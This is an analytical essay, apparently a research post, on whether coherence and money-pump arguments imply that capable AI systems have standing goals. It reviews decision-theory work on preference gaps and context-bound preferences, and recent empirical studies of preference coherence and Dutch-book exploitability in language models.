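Any behavior maximizes some utility function, because a function can be defined to reward exactly that behavior. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes a function that rewards exactly those twitches. An assistant that hoards storage when it runs servers but not when it plans weddings maximizes a function that rewards hoarding only in the first case. So describing a system as a maximizer of expected utility doesn't show that it has goals in any ordinary sense, let alone the same goal in every context.

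Even an agent that pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what it started with might have wanted that exact series. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to a traveler who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. The airline has not exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

Gustafsson tries to rule out such excuses by treating two outcomes as different only when it can be rational to prefer one of them. He argues it is irrational to care whether you could have kept A for free, so the circular trader can't cite that as a reason for its choices. This may protect the axioms as rules for rational people. But a trained network's choices could depend on the path as well as the result, whether or not that is rational.

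Fernandez replied to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted the mathematics but argued that some utility functions are much better predictors than others. A short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly would predict the twitching robot. A program that modeled the whole world and searched it for the best twitch would be far longer and no more accurate. A chess program, by contrast, is much easier to predict by asking what move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximizer of expected utility is the shortest or most efficient way to predict it. He expected most such systems to pursue convergent subgoals.

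Shah answered that this would prove too much. Some of his relatives can best predict what their laptops will do by imagining that the machines want something, but they needn't worry about the laptops taking over. He also thought Fernandez had conceded the main point by basing his argument on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization.

Fernandez's test is still useful because it shows why a compact goal is more informative than a list of everything an agent does. But a system could pass the test without having a standing goal. The shortest accurate description of the assistant might be that it finds out what the current job requires and does it well. This describes a planner and implies that the assistant will lose interest in the server password on Tuesday.

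### Options an agent can't rank

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem supports the conclusion of the coherence argument. Such a theorem would have to show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to end up with something worse than it could have had. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't address such losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closer, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

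An agent that has to take one of two options can still violate completeness, because it can lack a preference between them without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 bills will take whichever comes with an extra cent. Someone with no preference between an apple and an orange may still have none when the apple comes with a cent. Gustafsson calls the second case a preferential gap. If the assistant has such a gap between a slightly faster website and a slightly better wedding, no single utility function can represent its preferences over both jobs.

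The simplest money pump for gaps starts with an agent that holds the apple. It has no preference against swapping the apple for the orange, or against then swapping the orange for the apple minus $1. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the apple it started with and $1 less. But it could just as well keep the orange after the first swap, so its preferences don't force it to lose anything.

Gustafsson devised a money pump that is harder to escape. The trader makes four offers in order, and the agent can accept at most one:

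1. Keep the apple and pay $1.
2. Keep the apple and pay $2.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay $1.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the apple for free. Suppose a dollar or two doesn't close its gap between the fruits. Suppose also that it is cautious, meaning it avoids any option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better.

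The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the orange minus $1 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the orange, so it would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the apple minus $2 and the orange, and again the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with the apple minus $2, with no chance of anything the agent prefers to the apple minus $1, so it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for its own apple.

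*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a rule that avoids the loss. The agent compares its plans at the outset, discards any that leads to something worse than another available plan, and never returns to a discarded plan. In the fruit example, the agent discards every plan that involves a payment and ends up with either fruit for free. Petersen proves that the rule protects an agent with gaps from certain losses, even when it is uncertain about what will happen, as long as its preferences contain no cycles like the coffee drinker's. The rule only chooses among options the agent has no preference between, so it never makes the agent act against its preferences.

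Gustafsson and Petersen disagree about whether options an agent has turned down should affect its later choices. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open matter, so the free apple is irrelevant once the agent has passed it up. Petersen's rule requires the agent to remember it. Their disagreement may be hard to settle as a question about rationality, but it matters less for predicting how AI will behave. Training that penalized losses could remove them by filling the gaps in the agent's preferences or by teaching it a rule like Petersen's, and no theorem shows that filling the gaps is more likely.

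John Wentworth once described an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom. It never trades, and he thought it would suffer no avoidable losses. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, he says Soares convinced him he was wrong, and that incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses. Petersen wrote partly to rebut that claim.

Even if the rule prevents losses, an agent might come to act as if it had no gaps in its preferences, because every option it turns down restricts its later choices. Petersen compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could equally well have chosen the water. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves limits on how far the gaps can close, and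 none close if no new options appear.

The question matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to build agents that will shut down when someone presses a button. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that designers could use incompleteness to build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but fit no overall utility function. Bales, however, suspects that the money pump argument for completeness does work when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

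### Pressure toward coherence

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goals, but thinks it makes them more likely. In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. It now pays $1 a week more than it first agreed to, and its user can't attend the classes it upgraded for.

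One could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence highest. But suppose the program has something like preferences, and it actually prefers that its user have money and a good membership. Then it is wasting money by its own standards. Both the program and its makers have a reason to change it, and less wasteful programs may outcompete it.

Grace expects such changes to be modest. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It could also become coherent by coming to value one exact sequence of red and blue balls, but that is much less likely. Once it settles on a value of about twelve, it wastes less and pushes harder to get the balls it values, so it has become more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

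Pressure toward coherence may not push a creature to give up goals that depend on context. Grace sees no inconsistency in a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day, and so no obvious pressure from within for it to change.

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is elsewhere. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. According to her summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), before a possible loss led an agent to reform itself, the agent would have to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk to make fixing it a priority, see the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences.

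In the comments on Grace's post, Ngo objected that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. If utility depends only on behavior, every agent maximizes it, and if it depends on preferences inside the agent, someone has to say what those are. He compared utility to the health points in a video game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are related to health, but they are a poor guide to how a body works.

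Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if doctors could use it to decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said the theory wouldn't help anyone build an artificial liver. Applied to AI, his point is that a utility function might summarize a system's choices while leaving out the concepts and desires that produce them. We would need those details to know whether the assistant's interest in storage lasts beyond Monday.

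### When avoiding losses costs too much

Bales argues that the pressure may often be weak. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still use majority vote, presumably because traders rarely exploit these cycles or because voting has other advantages.

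Someone can exploit an agent's circular preferences only if they know about them and control the goods involved. Someone in that position might find it easier to lie to the agent. An AI with perfectly coherent preferences could still fall for a fraud or lose money to a better-informed investor, so coherence offers less protection than money-pump arguments imply.

Coherence also takes effort and computation. Developers working to make a system's preferences consistent could instead teach it about finance, which might save it more money. Calculating expected utility over a detailed picture of the world quickly becomes intractable. A system can simplify the picture and lose detail, or approximate the calculation and lose some of its coherence.

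Circular preferences have a third disadvantage if an AI that has them helps train its successor. To make the successor coherent, the AI has to leave out one of its own preferences, so the successor may spend resources on something the first AI ranks below an alternative.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to money pumps probably outweigh the advantages. He still expects some pressure toward maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that a system often faces or in which it is likely to be exploited. An assistant might therefore become careful about spending on server jobs while keeping inconsistencies that no one has reason to exploit.

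### Whether the agent cares about outcomes

Shah's reply to Grace showed that they disagreed less than it first seemed. Grace distinguished agents that weakly have goals, which sometimes have some drive towards an outcome, from agents that strongly have goals, which pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence might push an agent from the first state to the second. He objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. He didn't think it was obvious that a superintelligent expert system would care about anything, or that GPT-3 did.

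So the argument also needs the premise that the agent cares about outcomes and not only about how it acts. A clerk who cares only about following the rulebook may refund the same customer twice if the rules require it. This costs the office money, but she hasn't lost anything she cares about.

Training on checkable results, such as whether code passes its tests, may supply that premise, because it favors whatever produces the result. Yudkowsky has defended the coherence argument along these lines. He thinks almost any training that grades later outcomes will penalize an agent for going around in circles, so the agent is very unlikely to end up wanting to do that for its own sake. This seems right, and the laboratories' growing reliance on such training makes the premise more plausible than it was in 2018. But the premise is still a prediction about what developers will reward, and no theorem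 guarantees it. The same model may also have learned from human ratings of its behavior, which could teach it to care about honesty or politeness whatever the outcome.

As with Legg and Hutter's measure, it matters whether one score covers both jobs. If developers score the website and the wedding separately, the assistant can value money differently in the two without lowering either score.

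## A trader who meets the same agent in two contexts

The money pumps in the previous section work on an agent whose preferences conflict within a single context. An agent whose preferences are consistent within each context can also lose money if the order of those preferences changes between contexts. An agent with context-bound motivation might lose money this way.

Suppose A is a ticket to an opera and B is a ticket to a football match on the same evening next month. At work, the agent prefers the opera and will pay $1 to swap B for A. At home, she prefers football and will pay $1 to swap A for B. She leaves for work on Monday with B. A trader meets her at the office, takes $1 and gives her A. That evening he meets her at her front door, takes another $1 and gives B back. She now has the ticket she started with but $2 less. If he does this on 20 working days, she loses $40.

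One ranking of preferences fits everything the agent does at work and a different one fits everything she does at home, so she is coherent within each context but not across them.

### What the trader needs

The trader can keep making money from the agent only if she can carry goods from one context to the other. If the office keeps every ticket bought there until the day of the show, she pays $1 for an exchange she wanted, getting A, but has nothing to swap when she goes home, so the trader earns nothing more.

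The trader also has to reach her both at work and at home. If he can meet her only at work, he sells her A on Monday, and on Tuesday she still has it. But two dealers who don't know about each other could make the same trades, one near her office and one near her home, as long as both could restock.

She loses money only if she also fails to see the pattern. If she knows on Monday morning that she will swap back in the evening, she is choosing between keeping B and having B with $2 less. Her work and home rankings both favor keeping the $2, so she refuses. If she misses the pattern on Monday but remembers the trades on Tuesday, she can refuse then.

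Even with foresight, she can lose money. Suppose she is at home with B and knows that the trader will visit her office once more, where she will pay $1 for A. At home she prefers B, so she might pay a locksmith $1 to lock the ticket away overnight so that she can't trade it at work. She avoids the daily loss but ends up with B and $1 less, when she could have kept B for nothing by refusing the trader.

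Finally, the trader exploits her only if A at work is the same thing to her as A at home. Suppose the goods are coats instead of tickets, a plain one that she likes to wear at the office and a bright one that she likes to wear at home. She makes the same swaps at the same prices, but each swap now gets her a day's use of the coat she wants, so she is in effect renting coats from the trader.

Software agents could meet the first three conditions more easily than people do. Credits and passwords move between jobs instantly, a stranger may be able to contact the same assistant in both jobs, and a new copy of the assistant has no memory of another copy's trades. The loss would usually fall on someone other than the agent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model's choices are circular, a counterparty can take money from the person the model acts for.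 That person has a reason to fix the problem even if the model doesn't, and could do so with a spending limit or a shared log.

### When two outcomes are really one

Drawing on the coat example, the ticket-holder could excuse herself by saying that "A at work" and "A at home" are different outcomes, so she never reversed a preference. The philosopher John Broome, like Gustafsson, allows such distinctions only when it can be rational to prefer one outcome to the other. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains the rule with Broome's example of a man called Maurice.

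Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences look circular until we split staying at home into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not.

Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, who wants only a good return on his investments. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He could use Maurice's method and call "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" a separate outcome. But this method would make any circular preferences look consistent, much as Shah's utility function fits any behavior.

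Broome's rule can separate the two cases only if we add a theory of which differences matter, and that theory is hard to supply. In Filipović's variant, Maurice rejects staying home because he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. It is hard to say whether feeling silly justifies the distinction without first deciding whether his preference is reasonable, which is what the rule was supposed to settle. Filipović suggests giving up these fine distinctions and accepting that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains and not in others.

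By Broome's rule, the ticket-holder has a poor excuse, because she will use the ticket once, at an opera next month, and where she stood when she bought it won't affect the performance. She would have a better excuse if she pinned the ticket above her desk and enjoyed her colleagues' admiration.

The trader could find out whether she cares about the distinction, justified or not, by offering her the whole day as a package. She can keep B for free, or pay $2 to hold A during office hours and get B back in the evening. If she pays, the trader is selling her something she values. If she doesn't, she was losing money by her own standards.

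### Three ways to stop the loss

The agent could adopt one ranking for both contexts. If she decides the opera is worth 50 cents more to her than the football wherever she is, she will pay at most 50 cents to swap, and only once. She now has a very small goal that holds in both contexts, since she pursues the opera at work and at home. She could still be thrifty at the office and extravagant at home about anything a trader can't carry between them.

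Or she could *refuse to undo earlier trades* by keeping a list of what she has paid to give up and not paying to get it back. If she buys A on Monday, she turns the trader away that evening, even though she would still rather have B. Petersen's rule for agents with preference gaps relies on memory in a similar way. The result is somewhat arbitrary, because she would have kept B if she had started at home. A trader might also get around the list by selling her the same ticket under another name. But she keeps both rankings, and only a record has to carry over between contexts, so this repair doesn't amount to a standing goal.

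The third repair is *a shared budget with separate aims*. A spending cap isn't enough, because a cap of $10 a month stops the trader only after five rounds. She has to look at the two purchases together and see that they cancel out. She could then keep B and spend $1 of the savings on something else she wants at work and $1 on something she wants at home. This is better than a round with the trader by either ranking.

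The shared budget gives her a reason to want money in both places, because a dollar saved at the office can now help at home. She can still want a different final outcome in each. Similarly, an assistant with a shared budget might have no final goal common to the servers and the wedding, yet treat money as worth acquiring on either job and keeping for the other. For anyone worried about AI systems accumulating resources, that could be nearly as bad as a standing goal. Giving each job an allowance that expires when the job ends would remove the incentive, but the trader could then drain both allowances.

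### Choices that people make one at a time

People make a related mistake even when both choices are on the same page. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 people to imagine facing two decisions at once and to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| First | A sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | A 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
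| Second | A sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | A 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Seventy-three percent of people took the sure gain of $240 and gambled to avoid the sure loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, the first gamble and the sure loss, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The odds are the same and every result is $10 better, so the unpopular pair *dominates* the popular one. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

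Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that this example is one of many. They call judging each decision separately *narrow bracketing*. Their proof uses the *risk premium*, the average value of a gamble minus the sure amount a person thinks is equally good.

The first gamble is worth $250 on average, so someone who takes $240 instead has a risk premium of at least $10. The second gamble lowers every result of the first by $1,000, so it is worth −$750 on average. Someone who prefers it to a sure loss of $750 has a negative risk premium. The two premiums differ by more than $10, which is enough for the person to give up $10 by choosing the wrong pair.

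In general, if shifting a gamble's payoffs up or down changes a person's risk premium by more than some amount, there is a pair of independent choices in which that person, if they bracket narrowly, gives up that amount. The only people safe from this are those with *constant absolute risk aversion*, whose premium for a gamble stays the same however far its payoffs shift, and very few people seem to be like this. From their survey data, Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that a typical person could be made to give up about $183 in a single pair of choices. They also proved that a slight tendency to bracket narrowly is enough to cause some dominated choices.

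Their own experiments found the mistake again, though less often when the stakes were small.

| Who chose, and for what | Chose the dominated pair in separate decisions | Chose it when the pairs were added up |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, large imaginary sums | 73% | 0% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory, small real sums | 28% | 0% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker's US survey, large imaginary sums | 66% | 6% |

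Showing people the totals worked less well in another example, where 29% still chose the dominated pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for this.

These results expose a weakness in the first repair, because a narrow bracketer can apply the same attitudes to gains and losses in every decision and still choose the dominated pair. A single ranking protects her only if it ranks her total results, and to use it she has to add up the results of her choices across decisions.

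Mathematical skill didn't help much either. People who answered three mathematical questions correctly chose dominated pairs slightly less often, and those who had taken a college mathematics course slightly more often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that about 89% of people bracket narrowly. These results are some evidence against the idea that general reasoning ability makes people consistent across decisions, although three questions are a crude measure of ability.

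### What a market would correct

Real money alone doesn't make people consistent, though one might expect markets to teach them consistency or drive the inconsistent out of business if traders profit from them. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory experiment, 28% of participants chose the dominated pair when they were paid for the results and 34% when they weren't, a difference that could easily be chance.

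Experience should help the ticket-holder more than someone who chooses the dominated pair. The ticket-holder can see her bank balance fall by $2 a day while her ticket stays the same. Someone who chooses the dominated pair sees only a win or a loss, not the missing $10, so she could make the same choice for years without learning anything from it.

Rabin and Weizsäcker did not study whether businesses would be willing and able to exploit narrow bracketers. Filipović cites a 2016 review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig as showing that there is often no evidence that violating the axioms of rationality harms people. That could mean that the violations are harmless or that few traders have looked for them.

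The ticket example illustrates Bales's point that this pressure may often be weak. If the agent earns $200 a day, the trader costs her 1% of her income, and a rival with better work habits could easily outdo her despite having the same flaw. The trader will stay away if finding out about her two rankings and travelling to both places costs him more than $2 a round. If he makes a good profit, a second trader can offer her the same swaps for 90 cents. Competition would push the price down towards the traders' costs, so she would lose less money without becoming any more consistent.

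The pressure to be consistent is strong only for things that people can trade. If a firm's departments value the same computer time at very different prices, someone can profit by buying from one and selling to the other, so the firm has a reason to set a common price. No trader can profit this way from a manager who is patient with clients and short-tempered with staff. Market pressure therefore favors something like the shared budget, with consistent values for money and computing power, more than it favors one final aim in every context.

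### Guaranteed profits against language models

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether models bet on what they say they believe. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave each model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its own beliefs. No model bet on the side its stated belief favored more than 79% of the time, and some did so less than half the time.

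Most of the models could bet correctly on something simple like a fair coin. Their bets were also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 85–90% between the directions they chose under two different betting goals. But the bets followed a different pattern from the models' stated beliefs. A trader could exploit this gap much as he could exploit the difference between work and home. If a model says that an event is 40% likely but bets as if it were 60% likely, he could sell it a $1 claim on the event for 55 cents when it is betting, then buy the claim back for 45 cents when it prices claims by its stated belief. He would keep 10 cents whether or not the event happens.

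These models are now old. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the probabilities a model states are relatively good measures of the beliefs that predict its actions, especially when the model is highly capable.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning. They gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as might happen if the questions came from different users.

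In one case, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader could buy $1 claims on the separate ranges from the model for about 78.3 cents in total and sell it a $1 claim on the combined range for about 81.7 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps about 3.3 cents.

Andrews and Sarkar looked for the best such set of bets and divided the guaranteed profit by the total stake. The average ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. These profits are hypothetical and serve as a measure of inconsistency. Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, since the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's comment that his gut feeling was around 70%, made it much less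 consistent.

Putting all 14 questions about a stock into one query cut the trader's guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B almost to zero. As with Tversky and Kahneman's gambles, presenting the choices together removed nearly all of the error. The model was the same in both versions, so it didn't need a new goal or more training to become consistent.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks separate sessions create a problem that no amount of training data can remove. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, he imagines a model that is unsure how to rank three options. It gives the order ABC a probability of 0.4, and BCA, CAB and CBA 0.2 each. If someone asks it to choose between A and B, the orders that rank A above B add up to 0.6, so its most likely answer is A. By the same sums, it picks B over C and C over A, so a trader can get it to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves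 it where it started.

The argument assumes that the model's probability stays spread across different rankings. It would not apply to a model that put nearly all its probability on one ranking, and training might well produce such a model for choices that matter. Goldstein also accepts that the barrier to consistency disappears within a single conversation, where the model's earlier answers are part of its input. He distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be consistent across all conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists only in one. The agent of the context could be fully coherent and have only task goals.

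Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI. This defense seems fragile, because a log of past trades shared between sessions could defeat it.

Models also show the attitudes that lead people to choose the dominated pair. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found that the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses instead of gains. A model that made Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions in separate sessions might therefore choose as most people did.

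Developers could train models to resist such traders. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a model against a simulated trader that looks for guaranteed profits. It also tests a method that needs less computation, which adjusts an untrained model's probabilities until they are consistent. Making the model's answers about a claim and its negation consistent raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. But making it give the same answer to two wordings of one claim lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%, so the consistency that protects a model from the trader doesn't make its answers true.

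None of these tests lets a model carry anything from one job to another. A more relevant test would give an assistant credit that it keeps between jobs, let a trader approach it during both the server job and the wedding, and vary whether it can read a record of its earlier trades. If being able to read the record were enough to stop the losses, the assistant could avoid being exploited by the trader while still wanting different things on the two jobs.

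## Whether more capable language models have more coherent preferences

If capability pushes a system towards acting as if it maximized a single quantity, more capable language models should have fewer circular preferences, and a single ranking should describe their choices better. Researchers have tested this by asking models to choose between thousands of pairs of options. Two large studies found that coherence rises with capability, but a stricter test found that it doesn't.

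### A kayak or a carbon tax

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 chat models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a national carbon tax in the United States, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each forced-choice question described two outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often a model chose one outcome over another.

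Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all, so a program chose which pairs to ask about next. It favored outcomes that seemed nearly tied or had come up only a few times.

The researchers then fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows the utility to vary from one answer to the next. The chance that the language model chooses x over y is then

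P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the kayak's average utility is one point higher than the fry cook job's, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how well a single ranking described each model by checking whether the fitted utilities predicted choices they had left out of the fit. Accuracy rose steadily with the models' scale. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for circular preferences. Choosing at random would produce these in 25% of such sets. The rate fell sharply with scale, to below 1% in the largest models.

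Larger models also had more definite preferences, and the utility they gave to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

The evidence is weaker on completeness, one of that theorem's axioms. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and treating such answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit better. But a model with a preferential gap could answer the same way. Adding one dollar to the $3,000 could distinguish indifference from a gap, like the extra cent with the apple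 and the orange, but the jump to $10,000 is too large to do so.

### Choices with work attached

Choosing a kayak in a questionnaire has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers in three experiments. In the first, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting a list of words. In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora. In the third, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, and began the one it chose. The researchers cut these last answers off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models weren't told this before choosing.

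Wang and colleagues measured coherence on the questions and the professional tasks. They sorted 200 questions into 20 groups of ten and had each model choose one question from every pair in a group, which gave 2,400 sets of three to check for cycles. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Scores ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

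More capable models had fewer cycles on the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. For six other measures of capability, the correlation ranged from −0.64 to −0.82. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with fitted choice probabilities further from 50%. The correlation between capability and strength was 0.51 on the questions and 0.55 on the professional tasks. These trends are clear, but a correlation of −0.67 leaves more than half of the variation between models unexplained.

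Some of the cycles came from models that favored an option because of its position. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored whichever task came first by odds of about 257 to 1. Because the order was random, a model that always took the first option would have cycles in about a quarter of the sets, the same as a model that chose at random. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation on the questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60. On the professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25, which could easily be chance.

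Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because cyclic preferences are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for judging whether a trader could exploit the model, but less helpful for judging whether capable models have better-ordered values, since they may just have lost a habit of picking the first option. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so this explanation is less likely to account for their result.

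Reasoning before answering may also explain part of the trend. The six least capable models in the set answered without reasoning first, while the six most capable could all reason. On the professional tasks, the average position bias corresponded to odds of about 11 to 1 in models that answered immediately and less than 2 to 1 in models that reasoned first.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

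Suppose an AI assistant would rather book a plain hall for a couple's wedding than save them $500. It should then also prefer booking a slightly better hall to saving them $500. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test on this principle in *Incoherent Values?*. They argue that coherent values should apply to new cases, so a ranking that only fits a fixed list of outcomes isn't enough.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. They call each set of seven versions a ladder. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 could put its versions in the intended order and the ladder passed two other checks, which left 100 of the original 146.

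Each model compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair, with each option first in half of the trials. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, from the worst version to the best. A curve passes only if the win rate never falls as the version improves. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate the rule with two curves:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
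|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The lower curve fails because version 5 wins slightly less often than version 4, although it is better. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that passed. Six models took the test both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
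|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Scores did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 in both settings, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, but they didn't test this.

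They also conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. The GPT-5.4 results seem to support this, since even Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full-sized model without it. But the large gains from reasoning all come from that family. Reasoning added only about two points for Nemotron and four for Opus, and it lowered GLM's score by almost nine.

Misunderstanding which version was better doesn't explain the models' failures. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 picked the better of two versions in 99.0% of direct comparisons, but only 41.3% of its curves passed. It often preferred version 5 to version 4 but chose version 4 more often than version 5 when each was compared with the same third outcome.

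### Small dips and flat lines

One could object that the test is too strict. With 20 trials per pair, one changed answer moves a win rate by 0.05, which can be enough to make a curve fail. If a model's true probabilities of choosing the seven versions were exactly those in the passing curve, and each answer were drawn independently with those probabilities, more than half of its measured curves would contain a dip even though its preferences were perfectly ordered.

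The models' actual answers were less random than that. Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Chance therefore probably explains only some of the dips.

Small errors also add up over the six steps of a ladder. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a score of 41.3% would mean that the win rate held or rose at about 86% of steps, and a score of 74.3% would mean about 95%. Across all 16 configurations, 77.2% of curves had a statistically significant upward trend, and a curve that only rose or only fell fit the measured win rates closely. The low scores show frequent local contradictions in preferences that are otherwise fairly orderly.

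The test is also lenient in a way that may matter more, since it passes a curve of seven zeros or seven ones. Such curves can be reasonable, because saving a child's life should win over even the best kayak. But a model can also score well by giving the same one-sided answer whichever version it gets.

Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were flat. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves had a significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Reasoning also reduced this share in all three GPT-5.4 models (from 86.1% to 76.8% in Nano). Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from more one-sided answers. Scoring only the curves that change between version 1 and version 7 would show how much.

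Ajayi and colleagues also found the lowest scores on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so the wording of a few statements could have produced the result.

### Whether a utility function comes cheap

Ajayi and colleagues repeat a philosophers' objection to the kind of evidence Mazeika and colleagues rely on. The objection is that finding a utility function shows little, because any set of choices fits some utility function. Rohin Shah's function, for example, fit the choices of the twitching robot.

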